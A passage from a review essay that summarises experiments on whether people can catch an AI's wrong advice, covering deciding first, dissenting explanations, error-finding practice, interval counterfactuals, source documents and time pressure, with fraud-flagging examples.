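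A recent medical experiment found no benefit from having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and half saw it first. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

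Over all 40 recordings, the two groups did about equally well. On the last ten, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer accepted 48% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% for people who saw its answer first. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the experiment, but Schlicker and colleagues did not report a separate test for the last ten recordings. Those recordings also came with a visual trace from a different heartbeat, which may have confused the two groups differently.

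People who gave their own answer first were as accurate in those answers at the end as at the beginning, but they became less confident in them. The AI's contradictions may have made them doubt themselves more than they doubted the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants said without prompting that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure. In an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who do enjoy it benefited more on average. Forcing designs may therefore be least helpful to the operators who are most likely to accept advice without much thought.

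Another kind of interruption is a question about the AI's approach. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before they saw the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Asking both questions worked no better. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it was less effective. For a fraud flag, the equivalent question might be what else would have to be true for the payment to be fraudulent, for instance that the customer isn't travelling.

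### A second model that disagrees

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. LIME's highlights have the same limitation if they show only the words that support the model's answer. An operator who also saw a case for the opposite answer might be less inclined to accept the model's.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tried this with the fake hotel reviews. They trained two models, one 87% accurate and the other 79%, and picked 20 reviews on which the two disagreed. The more accurate model, whose answer everyone saw, was right on 12 of these. The 178 participants were in four groups:

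- One saw only the main model's answer.
- One also saw LIME's highlights of the words that supported it.
- One saw those highlights and then the second model's opposite answer, with its own supporting highlights.
- One saw the words that counted for and against the answer, both from the main model.

People who saw the second model's case accepted significantly fewer of the main model's eight wrong answers than people who saw only the supporting highlights. They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's highlights for and against, so the effect did not come simply from seeing more highlighted words. They reported the least trust in the AI of any group.

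Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If people in a two-choice task catch more of a model's mistakes without becoming more accurate, they must also reject more of its right answers, by about the same number. People who saw both models' cases agreed with the main model about as often as a separate group who never saw its answers, so the second explanation may simply have cancelled the influence of the first. This did little harm here because the main model was right on 60% of the chosen reviews and people alone on 61%, but it would be harmful with a model much more accurate than its users.

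The experiment also can't show how much LIME contributed, because no group saw the second model's answer without its highlights. People may have responded mainly to the news that another model disagreed. Disagreement can itself be a useful sign of a doubtful case, but the two models disagreed on only 10% of the reviews. Reingold and colleagues describe how to train a model to disagree about a chosen case, and one version of their method succeeded for over 90% of reviews. If a bank did this for every flag, analysts would see arguments against correct flags as well as wrong ones, and disagreement would no longer show which payments were doubtful.

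People can also read too much into agreement. In the trivia tournament, teams whose wrong first answer matched one AI's answer failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Practice at finding the model's errors

Practice could teach people when a model tends to go wrong, which they can't learn from a single list of features. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a form of practice based on LIME. Its 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews with LIME's highlights, worked through eight practice reviews and then judged ten more. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

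During practice, three of the four groups corrected the highlights and decided whether the AI's answer was right. They then saw whether it was, and which highlights they should have changed. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. The results for the three practice groups combined were:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 |
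| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |

All of these figures fell, although He and colleagues had expected them to rise, and the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The practice may not have caused that fall, because the change in accuracy did not differ significantly between the practice groups and the control group. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study and may have been tired by the end. Those who practised also found it mentally demanding.

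A bank could avoid several features of this practice. The AI was wrong on half the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Participants already underestimated the AI, thinking it was right about 60% of the time when it was right 80% of the time, and the practice gave them more reasons to doubt it. In the group that saw the AI's wrong answers first, RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29.

The feedback on the highlights was also of limited use. He and colleagues had decided by hand how each word should count, using guidelines for spotting fake reviews. Participants therefore learned that "hotel" ought to be neutral, but not whether the AI was more often wrong when it treated "hotel" as a sign of a fake. Practice might work better if it kept the model's usual share of mistakes and pointed out which reasons accompany them, but this experiment did not test that.

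### Ranges instead of weights

A counterfactual for a house price might be that the model would have predicted more than £300,000 if the house had been 12 square metres larger. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as any floor area between 110 and 140 square metres. Unlike a weight of +0.2 for floor area, a range gives the user some idea of where the model's output changes.

Single counterfactuals had no detectable benefit in Haag's pooled results. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared them with intervals, feature-importance scores and no explanation. The 236 participants first estimated house prices while seeing the AI's prediction. Only the group with intervals came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so the evidence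 that intervals beat feature scores is weaker than the paper's claim of "superiority" suggests.

Participants then tried to predict the AI's output on new houses, and none of the explanations helped. Finally, they chose whether to let the AI set the price or set it themselves. People with intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people without explanations, but not when three of the ten facts about the house were hidden. Röber and colleagues did not report separately how often people relied on good and bad predictions. The AI's estimates were generally closer than people's own, so the intervals could have helped just by making people rely on it more. The intervals added little time to the study, which took roughly 24 minutes without explanations and 25 with intervals.

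### Sources and arguments that people can check

Fok and Weld argued that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. For a fraud flag, the system might show the customer's flight booking or recent card payments at the airport, whether or not the model had used them.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a fact-checking task with eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents that participants could open on the same screen. Participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The AI was right on half the claims. One group also read the AI's reasons for the verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

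| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Documents and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Documents and reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People in every group used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This suggests the documents helped, but everyone had them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Rejecting a verdict was also easier than it is in most jobs, because participants didn't have to work out the right answer themselves.

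The explanations did reduce how much people checked. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some people evidently treated the written reasons as a summary and did not look at the source. Participants also used the AI's verdict more often when its stated certainty was high (63% against 47%), although Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that its certainty did not indicate whether it was right.

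Readers can also check an argument if each step follows from facts in front of them, as they could with the routes drawn through the mazes. Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions involve arguments of this kind. As with the puzzles, the AI was right on six of the ten questions and each group had 20 people. "Corrected" means the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
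|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed more correct advice and corrected more mistakes, and few other aids have achieved both. They were also more accurate than the AI alone and rated the explanations highly. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people who could question a chatbot abandoned most of their correct answers when the software was wrong.

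The result needs repeating with more people. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one set is probably a copying error. No group answered the questions without AI, so it is unclear whether people did better with the explanations than they would have alone. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people working alone got 67% of such questions right. The same kind of explanation was also associated with the fewest corrected mistakes on the visual puzzles. Readers may find it harder to check a description against the shapes in a puzzle, and a fraud flag gives them even less to check.

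### Deadlines and newcomers

Having people decide before seeing the AI's advice has the clearest test under time pressure. In the alien puzzles, people followed more bad advice when hurried, but the increase was smaller if they decided first. Deciding first also took them longer. An analyst with 25 seconds per payment could not complete a compulsory 30-second wait.

Greinecker's "Where's Waldo?" experiment also showed the AI's confidence to people working under a time limit. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy instead made people wait ten seconds before they could submit an answer. Warren and colleagues gave everyone five minutes per claim, so they could not measure the effect of the time limit. The experiments on dissenting explanations, error-finding practice and intervals did not compare hurried people with unhurried ones.

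None of these studies compared newcomers with people who had long used the same AI. The trivia tournament came closest to following newcomers as they learned. The players knew the game well but at first knew nothing about their two AI teammates. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time early on and 75% later. Teams had confidence scores and explanations throughout, but they also saw how often each AI had been right during play, so the improvement may have come more from that record than from the scores and explanations.
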